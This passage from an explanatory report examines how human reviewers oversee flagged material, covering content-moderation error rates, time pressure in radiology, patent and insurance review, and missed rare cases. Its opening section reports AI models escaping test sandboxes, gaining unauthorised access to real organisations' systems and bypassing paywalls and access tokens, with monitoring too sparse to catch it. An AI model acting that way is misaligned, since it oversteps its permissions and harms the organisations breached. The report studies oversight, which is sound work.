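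### Cybersecurity tests that nobody had read

Anthropic took about seven months to discover that one of its models had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, the disclosure prompted the company to review its own tests, and it found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

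That search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic thought Claude might have had internet access, but it missed some. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material to share with METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In all four cases Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had set up the test environment wrongly, leaving it connected.

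US Representative Casar complained in a follow-up letter that Anthropic had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test its original search covered. He also asked whether the company could now confirm that the first three incidents were the only ones, which was a good question because there was a fourth.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about one time in 16, so this one probably catches more than half. Four cases are too few to show that it catches nearly all of them, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search.

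Routine monitoring had little chance of finding the incidents sooner. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic monitored only 0.2% of the part of its traffic where they happened. If that rate already applied in January, any given exchange had a one in 500 chance of being monitored. OpenAI's promise of human review within 30 minutes would not help in such a case, because it applies only after a monitor has flagged something.

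In October Anthropic disclosed further, milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Examples include Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, and said the cases it had found so far had done minimal harm.

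## How content-moderation workforces operate and how often they err

Social-media platforms employ the largest and best-documented group of hidden reviewers. These content moderators work behind automatic filters, much as OpenAI's reviewers do, but there are thousands of them. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to publish figures about their work, and the largest platforms must report every six months. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says these reports must include the error rate of a platform's automated systems and the languages its moderators know. Platforms published the first reports in a standard format in February 2026.

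### One post

Suppose a woman in Malta photographs a threat of violence painted on her neighbour's wall and posts the picture on Facebook, with a caption in Maltese asking who did it. She isn't threatening anyone, but the picture contains threatening words. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, describes how Facebook can handle such a post.

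Matching software compares the photo with material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and usually removes near-identical copies. A classifier estimates how likely the post is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the software can leave the post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or send it to a moderator. Other users can also report the post. If one reports it as illegal under the DSA, a person decides, although Meta applies the same decision to duplicate reports. The median time to act on such a report was 9.2 hours.

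Software ranks each post in the moderators' queue by how severe its possible harm is, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A threat would rank high on severity, while a photo that only a dozen people have seen could wait behind other posts.

A Meta moderator judges each post against the company's written rules, the Community Standards. In some regions, a tool highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. A moderator who removes a post also labels it with the rule it broke, and Meta trains its classifiers on these labels. If a moderator can't read a post's caption properly and mistakes the photo for a threat, the classifiers may learn the same mistake.

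Meta audits random samples of decisions by both moderators and software. Users can also appeal, and the median wait for a decision on their appeals was under an hour. Users who lose may be able to go to the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, or to an independent body certified under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Software made 81% of the 23.8 million removals of ordinary posts and comments on Facebook in the EU in those six months, but its share varied widely by type of violation:

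| Reason for removal | Removals | Share automated | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% | 27% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% | 55% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% | 16% |

The woman's post would fall into the last row, where people make nearly nine in ten removals. Spam alone accounts for almost half of all removals, so the overall figure of 81% is a poor guide to who judges threats.

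Users won appeals over nudity far more often than appeals over threats or hate speech. Perhaps the software makes more obvious mistakes, such as removing a photo of a statue, and the first human reviewer corrects them. Moderators may also be more inclined to agree with an earlier moderator than with a classifier. These figures do not show how much each explanation contributes.

### The workforce

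In 2020, about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram, according to Paul Barrett's NYU Stern report from that year, *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants*. Outsourcing firms employed the overwhelming majority of them. Another 10,000 or so checked YouTube and other Google products, and Twitter had about 1,500. Barrett called these numbers grossly inadequate and wanted the platforms to employ moderators directly.

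Meta still uses outside firms and says they let it cover more time zones, languages and markets. It says its safety and security team has around 40,000 people, but some of them don't review posts, so the number can't be compared with Barrett's 15,000.

Platforms rarely publish how many items a moderator handles in a shift, but Barrett's figures allow a rough estimate. According to VentureBeat's coverage of the report, he estimated that users and software flagged more than 3 million items a day on Facebook. If 15,000 moderators working five days a week reviewed all of them, each would handle about 280 per shift, or one every 1.7 minutes over eight hours. The true number per shift was lower if software settled some of the items.

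TikTok reported having 6,354 moderators in the EU in the first half of 2024 (Euronews, 2024). In the first half of 2026 it had 3,738, or 41% fewer, for 189 million monthly users. It removed about 104 million items in those six months, 94.1% of them without human review (Social Media Today, 2026). People were involved in the other 6 million or so removals, but moderators also read posts that they decide to leave up, so their workload was larger.

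Moderators can't properly judge posts in languages they can't read. In 2024 TikTok had six moderators for Estonian, eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian, and none for Maltese or Irish. A caption that explained a photo might therefore have reached someone who couldn't read it. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compared moderator numbers with estimates of how much people post in each language. It found that smaller platforms left millions of EU users without any moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, though widely spoken, had far fewer moderators per unit of content than English.

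It is also hard to tell from the official figures whether a person made a given decision. Besides their six-monthly reports, platforms must send a record of each decision to a public EU database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the two for eight platforms in the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because it often acted almost as soon as a user posted. An auditor who used only the database would mistake automated decisions for human ones.

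### What platforms have said about their mistakes

Barrett estimated that Facebook made about 300,000 moderation mistakes a day. He multiplied the 3 million items flagged each day by the 10% error rate that the company had reported for its moderators. The estimate depends on that rate being accurate, and it leaves out harmful posts that nobody flagged.

Meta published a similar estimate for its removals in January 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) restated that the company had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one to two in every ten of those removals may have been mistakes. At 2 million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day. The estimate excludes action against large-scale spam attacks. Including it would probably have lowered the error rate, because spam is easy to recognise.

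Meta responded by removing less. For less severe violations, it would rely more on user reports before acting. Later that year it began to publish its "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. Meta reported precision of over 90% for Facebook and over 87% for Instagram in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), and about 91% and 92%, respectively, for the first half of 2026 in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

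Facebook's error rate was 10% in 2020, between 10% and 20% in late 2024, and about 9% in 2026. The 2020 figure was for moderators, while the later ones cover removals by people and software together, so these rates don't show that moderation got worse and then recovered. Meta also wrote that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything posted, which is true but not very informative, because it removed less than 1% of posts overall.

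Higher precision can also come at the cost of more misses. A company that removes only the clearest violations will make few wrongful removals and leave more harmful posts up. Trujillo and colleagues collected the platforms' own figures on this for their automated systems:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
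| X | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook's software missed nearly half of the violations but still had an accuracy that rounds to 100%, because nearly all posts are harmless. YouTube's catch rate is so low that the company may have calculated it differently from the others. The platforms produced all of these figures themselves, and Trujillo and colleagues found problems with every platform's data, so the table is a poor guide to which platform is safest.

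Meta has some evidence that it did not simply let harmful posts through. Its estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules, which it calls prevalence, stayed about the same in most categories during 2025.

### Three measures of error

A platform can estimate how often it errs by having someone check a sample of decisions or by counting how many it reverses on appeal. Neither method gives the true error rate, which is the share of decisions that a person applying the rules with full context and enough time would find wrong.

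Imagine that a platform removes 1,000 posts and that 100 of them broke no rule. The true error rate among removals is 10%.

An auditor re-reviews 1,000 moderation decisions, 100 of which are wrong, and catches 60 of the mistakes. The auditor misses the other 40, perhaps because the auditor and the original moderator had the same training and misread the same slang. The auditor also objects to 10 correct removals. In total, the auditor disagrees with 70 of the original decisions, so the platform reports an accuracy of 93%.

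Ninety people appeal, 50 of whom did nothing wrong. The platform restores 35 of those 50 people's posts, along with 5 that did break the rules. It can then report that it reversed 4% of its removals, or that 44% of appeals succeeded. A critic will probably quote the 44% and the company the 4%, but neither figure shows that the true error rate is 10%.

Meta's reversal rates vary widely depending on what is counted. On Facebook in the EU, users appealed 2.25 million removals in the first half of 2025, and Meta restored 786,034 posts, or 35%. Meta reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram combined. Across all platforms, according to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions since the Digital Services Act came into force, and platforms reversed 30% of them.

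Meta admits that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored" and calls its reversal rate only a rough indicator of accuracy. TikTok (2023) was less cautious in its first DSA report, treating appeal outcomes as the relevant measure of how well its automated moderation worked. A platform could improve its results on that measure by making appeals harder to file, even if it made just as many errors.

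Reversal rates by language are also an unreliable measure of how often moderation errs. On Facebook, Meta reversed 24.7% of automated actions on posts in Maltese and 23.1% in Italian, but only 5.9% in Slovenian and 6.4% in Estonian. Slovenian users may get better decisions than Italian users, or they may just appeal less. All 24 languages have a higher rate than the overall 4.1%, presumably because the overall figure also covers accounts and other items that have no language.

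Appeals can also reveal misses if people who reported a post can complain that it is still up. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary posts and removed the post in about 10% of cases. Appeals Centre Europe is an independent organisation that settles disputes between users and six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them (Euronews, 2026).

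The 70% figure is not an error rate for all hate-speech decisions, because people who take a complaint to an outside body probably have stronger cases than most. It also isn't directly comparable with Facebook's 10%, which covers every kind of violation. But the centre judged the posts by the platforms' own policies, and the gap is large enough to suggest that platform staff who check each other's decisions may share a reading of the rules that an outsider would reject. An internal audit would count decisions based on that reading as correct.

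### Strain and training

Moderators spend their working days looking at material most people would not want to see. Meta acknowledges that the work can be hard, and its contracts with outsourcing firms require psychological support, including a 24-hour programme.

There is much less evidence on whether the strain makes their decisions worse. The DSA requires platforms to report error rates for automated systems, and Meta gives none for its moderators, so outsiders can't compare the accuracy of new moderators with that of experienced ones, or of people who watch violent videos all day with that of people who sort spam. The direction of any effect is also uncertain, because a distressed moderator might remove too much and a numb one too little. High staff turnover could lower accuracy simply by leaving more of the work to beginners, but that also needs measuring.

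Meta's reporting shows that training changes moderators' judgement. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity and of graphic violence rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and bullying rose on Facebook. Meta attributed this largely to better training and review procedures, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples used to measure prevalence. Users had not necessarily posted anything worse. If the new labels were more accurate, the earlier figures understated the problem and cannot be reliably compared with the new ones.

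### Replacing moderators with AI

TikTok's moderation staff in the EU had fallen to about 3,670 by the second half of 2025, then grew slightly in early 2026 before the company announced new cuts. TRT Haber's *TikTok yüzlerce çalışanı yapay zeka ile içerik denetimi kapsamında işten çıkarıyor* reported that TikTok would dismiss hundreds of moderators as it moved to AI. Israel (2026), in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa*, described cuts by both companies in Ireland and Spain, and added that they were moving some of the work elsewhere rather than automating all of it. Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reported that dismissed workers were still fighting TikTok's decision in November.

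Meta's stated reason is that newer AI models do the job better. In December 2025 it said that large language models had beaten both its existing software and its human reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities, a common scam tactic. It planned to move to such models over the next few years and keep people for the most sensitive and difficult cases.

By June 2026, AI was doing half of Meta's content review, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). That headline goes further than other accounts of the plan. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times, described a goal of handing AI more than 90% of the review workload for specific formats by the end of the year. Meta could meet that goal and still keep well over a tenth of its moderators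 if other formats take up most of their time.

Some Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's AI content moderation push had resulted in a mess. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes one who described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees also said that the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removes posts it should leave up. Users then find it harder to reach anyone who can fix the mistake.

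Meta replied with test results, which *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reproduces. On average, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. If moderators wrongly removed 100 posts and rightly removed 900, the AI would wrongly remove about 87 and rightly remove 990. Using the AI would also spare people from having to look at the material.

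Both sides could be right, because an average can improve while decisions in Maltese, which has few posts, get worse. The employees are anonymous and have seen only parts of the system, but Meta has published too little about its test to rule out their complaint. It would help to know the results by language and type of violation, and who decided which answers were correct.

That last question will matter more as the moderators leave. Meta has used human labels both to train its software and to check it. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence as well. If the AI that removes posts and the AI that measures prevalence both fail to recognise a new slur, Meta's figures will not show the failure. Thousands of moderators with different backgrounds are less likely to all share a blind spot.

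A software error can also affect moderation everywhere at once. Meta disclosed in the same report that a bug had briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals in late 2025, but it did not say how it found the bug. Its engineers watch for signs such as a sudden rise in appeals, and they would need people to check whether those appeals were justified.

### From posts to agent transcripts

When AI companies oversee their own agents, as in content moderation, people see little beyond what a filter selects. The 52% catch rate of Facebook's software is a warning for these companies, since Meta has worked on its filters for years and has far more training examples than anyone has of misbehaving agents.

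Reviewing agent transcripts is quite different from moderating posts. A moderator can often judge a post in a minute or two, while an agent's transcript may contain hundreds of commands, each harmless on its own. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers were reading about 50 full transcripts a week, fewer than the number of posts a Facebook moderator might have reviewed in two hours in 2020. Moderation error rates are therefore weak evidence of how often those researchers are wrong.

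Moderators' mistakes tend to produce complaints. A user whose photo is wrongly removed can see that it has gone, and someone who sees a real threat left up can report it. Platforms get millions of these corrections a year, though they are a biased sample of the mistakes. But when a reviewer approves a transcript in which an AI agent quietly took data it shouldn't have, there may be nobody who knows enough to complain.

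Rule-breaking posts are also common enough for a platform to find by random sampling. Meta estimates the prevalence of graphic violence on Facebook at about 0.2%, so a random sample of 10,000 views would include around 20 cases. Anthropic found four serious incidents when it searched about 481 million transcripts. If there were no others, a random sample would need about 120 million transcripts to include one on average. Reading that many at 50 a week would take roughly 46,000 years.

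## What time pressure does to reviewers' error rates

Reviewers usually make more mistakes when they have less time per case, but how many more depends heavily on the task. In the case of the man who asked ChatGPT about a car park and, two days later, about a rifle, a reviewer with thirty seconds would read the flagged question about the rifle and perhaps the messages on either side of it. With ten minutes, the same reviewer could also find the question about the car park and connect both to the manager the man hated.

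People tend to make more errors when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed-accuracy trade-off. They often model it as a tally, in which the reviewer collects imperfect clues one at a time and decides once enough of them point the same way. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time and the reviewer goes with the majority. The error rate is 30% with one clue, 22% with three, and 10% with nine. A deadline that leaves time for only five of the nine raises the error rate from 10% to 16%. Whitaker and Cox's study of student radiographers, *An investigation to ascertain whether or not time pressure influences the accuracy*, cites research indicating that time pressure can also make people settle for weaker evidence.

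The tally assumes that each clue adds new information. A moderator who doesn't know a slang word will still misread it on the fifth reading, so extra minutes won't help much.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the trade-off in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, because its effort is easier to count than a person's. The model checked drafts with planted defects and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught 32% of the defective drafts with one lookup, 48% with three, and 100% with nine, which covered every line. A random first lookup would have found the defect 15% of the time, so the model was fairly good at guessing where to look.

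The model's instructions in the experiment also counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check of 27 minutes was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts had an error. If 1% did, skipping the check would lose an average of six minutes per draft. A company whose queue is mostly harmless can use the same reasoning to justify quick checks, unless it considers a miss far worse.

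### Radiologists and patent examiners

In *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors* (2015), Sokolovskaya discusses a pilot study of how reading speed affects radiologists' errors. Sokolovskaya and colleagues first timed five experienced radiologists at their normal pace. Each radiologist then read 12 abdominal CT scans at that pace and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10%) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster pace.

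An effect this large is unlikely to be pure chance, but 60 scans per condition are too few to measure it precisely. If the readings are independent, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percentage points. Sokolovskaya said that a larger study at several hospitals should confirm the result.

There is much more data on patent examiners. The US Patent Office cuts examiners' time per application each time they move up a pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* followed about 9,000 examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012.

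| Pay grade | Hours for an AI application | Hours for a simple tool | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 |

The last column compares examiners with their own earlier record, so the promotion of lenient examiners can't alone explain its results. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a technical field, so senior examiners do not receive better ones. As their hours fell, examiners searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to justify.

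A higher grant rate could still mean that experienced examiners recognise good applications faster. Controlling for years of experience cuts the rise at the top grade to about 10 percentage points, but Frakes and Wasserman (2017) caution that the effects of promotion and experience are very difficult to separate. The last promotions also end the review of examiners' decisions by a colleague, though grant rates rose at earlier promotions too, which left that review in place.

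Decisions by other patent offices can help show whether the extra grants were mistakes. In *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman*, Wasserman told the US Senate that patents granted at the top grade were seven percentage points less likely to succeed in both Europe and Japan, where the offices spend more on each application. With five more years of data, Wasserman estimated that doubling examiners' time would reduce patents by about 80,000 a year and correspondence by about half a round per application, perhaps because rushed examiners send out poor rejections that they later have to redo.

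The examiners tend to err toward granting patents because US law presumes that an application deserves one. An examiner who runs out of time to find a reason for rejection is supposed to grant the patent. The easiest decision differs in other review systems. For someone reading flagged conversations, it is probably to dismiss the case, since a ban or a call to the police takes more work to justify. If so, time pressure would produce more misses than false alarms.

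### Seconds per denial at Cigna

At Cigna, denying a claim was the easy decision. A former company doctor described the process to ProPublica: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." That is 0.2 seconds per claim, compared with an average of 1.2 seconds in the internal documents.

Cigna disputes this account. In a press release, Cigna (2023) described the process, PxDx, as a way to pay doctors faster for a small number of fairly inexpensive procedures. In a fuller reply, it says that PxDx covers about 50 tests and procedures, runs after patients have received the treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks (Cigna). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna's lawyers called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other figure. They said the doctors review the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy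 and other basic information before approving a denial.

Cigna and ProPublica agree that doctors receive claims in batches but disagree about what the doctors do with them. Cigna says that each doctor receives no more than 50 claims at a time for individual review, according to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*.

The number of denials also limits how long the reviews could have taken. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022, according to an internal scorecard. If Dopke had done nothing else for eight hours every weekday, the reviews would have averaged just under ten seconds each. The average could therefore be well above 1.2 seconds and still be very short.

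More time might not have helped much, because the doctors did not see patients' records. Software had already compared the codes, and a doctor who looked at the same codes for a minute would probably have reached the same answer. Dopke denied a claim for a $350 vitamin D test from Nick van Terheyden, himself a physician, who appealed to Cigna. A second company doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although van Terheyden's doctor had used the test to find the deficiency. An outside doctor then reviewed the medical record and found the test justified. The second denial seems to have resulted from the rule rather than from haste. Appeals would reveal few such mistakes, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

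Time matters more when the doctor has a file to read. In *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*, Rucker and Armstrong (2024) reported that Debby Day, a Cigna doctor, found wrong names, body parts and diseases in cases prepared by the company's nurses. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day corrected the error, which would almost certainly have led to a denial. She says her bosses warned her in 2020 that she could lose her job if she didn't work faster.

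No court has decided how long the PxDx reviews took. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the patients' claims and let others go ahead. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that the two sides were still questioning witnesses that August, after Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages.

### Minutes per AI answer

People who rate Google's AI answers have more time than Cigna's doctors, but also much more to check. In September 2025 the Guardian interviewed contractors who rate answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reproduces part of its report. One rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more. Another, Rachael Sawyer, had about ten minutes per task and dozens of tasks a day,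 according to Briefly's *How thousands of overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* recounts a Bloomberg report that some raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, had as little as three minutes.

Halving a time limit can more than halve the time left for checking. Reading 500 words at 250 words a minute takes two minutes, so when the first rater's limit fell from 30 minutes to 15, the time left after reading fell from 28 minutes to 13. If an answer contains 15 factual claims, that leaves less than a minute to check each. Raters told the Guardian they worried that the product was unsafe, but the published accounts do not measure whether their ratings got worse.

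Time limits tend to tighten when work grows faster than staff. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the time each needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. A company with too few reviewers must leave some cases unread or rush them all. If the load grows 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the shortage by only 2.6 years. A company can slow the growth by making its filter flag less, but the filter will then miss more. Naito has not calibrated the model to real review teams.

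There is little direct evidence about how a time limit affects people who check AI output. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people compared pairs of texts and chose the one that seemed more human. The fastest quarter of choices, made in under 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly between the experiment's two groups of writers, while slower readers leaned towards one group. But participants chose their own pace, and those who rushed may have cared less.

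Some planning ignores the trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated how officials could use AI flags to find mistakes in US food benefits. It varied the time per flag from 2.5 to 10 minutes but assumed that reviewers would correct the same errors at any speed, so faster review appears to save money without missing more errors. That assumption is acceptable for testing how costs vary, but it makes the results unsuitable for setting a time limit.

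### Estimating the effect with SPAR-H

Safety engineers sometimes have to estimate an error rate before anyone has measured it. SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, starts with a nominal error probability of 1 in 100 for tasks that involve working out what is going on. (For simple actions, such as turning a switch, it is 1 in 1,000.) The analyst then multiplies this by factors for eight conditions, including these three:

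| Condition | Level | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate, about two-thirds of what the task normally needs | 10 |
| | Nominal | 1 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 |
| | High | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 |
| Complexity | High | 5 |
| | Moderate | 2 |
| | Nominal | 1 |

Suppose a reviewer has six minutes for a flagged conversation that normally takes nine. The reviewer is under high stress, the case is moderately complex, and the other five conditions are normal. The multipliers for time, stress and complexity are 10, 2 and 2, so the error probability is 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 40%.

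Multiplying several bad conditions can produce probabilities above 100%, so SPAR-H uses a correction when three or more of them count against the person:

P = (N × F) / (N × (F − 1) + 1)

N is the nominal probability, F is the combined multiplier, and P is the estimated probability of error. Here P is 0.4 / 1.39, or about 29%. With the full nine minutes, only stress and complexity would count, and the estimate would be 4%. Losing three minutes makes the estimated error rate about seven times as high.

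These multipliers are less precise than they look. Their developers based them largely on older methods and expert judgement about nuclear plants, not on experiments with people reading chatbot conversations. When several teams of analysts applied SPAR-H and similar methods to the same simulated emergencies, their estimates varied considerably.

The radiology study also suggests that SPAR-H's time multiplier can be too high. At their normal pace, the radiologists had a major miss in 10% of scans. Multiplying that by ten would predict a major miss in every scan, but at double speed the rate was 27%. Their normal pace may have included some slack, so half the usual time may have been more than barely adequate. SPAR-H is more useful for identifying which conditions deserve attention than for predicting a reviewer's error rate.

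### When speed costs little

Some people lose little accuracy by working faster. Whitaker and Cox gave 21 final-year radiography students 30 X-ray images, half of them abnormal, with 15 seconds per image, 30 seconds or unlimited time. Accuracy was 83% with 15 seconds, 78% with 30 seconds and 75% with unlimited time. The students with 15 seconds raised fewer false alarms, perhaps because they had no time to convince themselves that they saw a fracture. But with only seven students per group, the differences could be due to chance. Compared with unlimited time, the effect of the 15-second limit could be anything from a 2-point loss to a 19-point gain.

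Whitaker and Cox also describe an experiment in which 14 radiologists read images at three speeds. Nearly all coped with half their usual time, and false alarms fell, but the radiologists said they could not keep up that pace. A short experiment can therefore underestimate the harm of daily quotas like those content moderators work under.

Records from ordinary hospital work are hard to interpret. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which CT reports with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes and those without took 25.0. Difficult scans probably take longer and cause more errors, which could hide any harm from rushing. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports that radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with an error and 34.1 on shifts without one. This comparison is biased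 toward showing harm from a heavier workload, because a shift with more exams has more chances for an error even if the risk per exam stays the same.

Faster readers may also simply be better readers. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that the radiologists Muroff and Berlin objected to generalising from studies of a few people reading a few scans. Their objection applies equally to the reassuring and the alarming studies.

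Reviewers can also save time without losing evidence by finding it faster. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met a list of legal requirements, with or without an AI assistant that cited relevant passages. With the assistant, they were 24% to 34% faster and also more accurate, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, with no sign that they missed more. There was no clear time saving for two of the requirements. The study did not cut the reviewers' time, so it does not show that they would have coped with a shorter deadline.

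## Why reviewers miss rare problems and trust the machine

A reviewer with plenty of time can still miss a harmful case if nearly all the others were harmless. Suppose the reviewer has already read thirty flagged conversations that day, all from thriller writers or people venting, and then opens the one about the car park and the rifle. It looks much like the others. The reviewer may dismiss it because such cases have always been harmless, or because the software gave it a low risk score.

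### Sensitivity and threshold

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed the effect of rarity in 2005 with a simulated baggage search. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later experiments found the same effect even when people could search as long as they wanted.

Psychologists usually explain this with signal detection theory, which treats how well a reviewer can tell harmful cases from harmless ones separately from how much evidence the reviewer demands. The theory assumes that the reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each case is. Impressions of harmless cases follow a bell curve, and those of harmful cases follow a second curve further up the scale. The curves overlap, so some harmless cases look worse than some harmful ones. The reviewer sets a threshold and calls everything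 above it harmful.

Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the reviewer's catch rate, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases the reviewer calls harmful. The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. A reviewer with 90% hits and 10% false alarms has a d' of 1.28 − (−1.28), or about 2.56.

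Now suppose the same reviewer demands more evidence, and hits fall to 70%. Since z(70%) is 0.52 and d' is still 2.56, z of the false-alarm rate must be −2.04, which corresponds to a rate of about 2%. The reviewer misses three times as many harmful cases as before, but is just as good at telling harmful cases from harmless ones.

When harm is rare, a strict threshold reduces the total number of mistakes. The table compares three thresholds on 1,000 cases, 20 of them harmful, with d' fixed at 2.56.

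| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 10% | 2.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Strict | 70% | 2% | 6.0 | 20.3 | 26.3 |
| Fewest errors | 41% | 0.3% | 11.9 | 2.5 | 14.4 |

A reviewer who only wanted to be right as often as possible would miss more than half of the harmful cases. The neutral threshold is the best choice only if a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, because there are 49 harmless cases for every harmful one.

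People do seem to move their threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, most of which compared searches where 2% to 5% of images contained a target with searches where about half did. When targets were rare, people's thresholds were stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while any change in sensitivity was too small to distinguish from zero. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

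People may also stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. This probably matters more for an agent's transcript with hundreds of commands than for a short post. Mind wandering may also explain misses, and *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is the main cause, based on a study of 60 people. The explanations are hard to separate, because a daydreaming reviewer who calls everything harmless produces few hits and few false alarms, just like an attentive one with a strict threshold for flagging problems.

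Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem for hidden reviewers. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was much larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and a reviewer who dismisses a conversation seldom learns whether that was correct. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people widen their idea of what they are looking for. A moderator who sees fewer and fewer real threats might start to count rude posts as threats. In search tasks, however, removing feedback has mostly eliminated the bias without reversing it.

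### Rare targets in professional work

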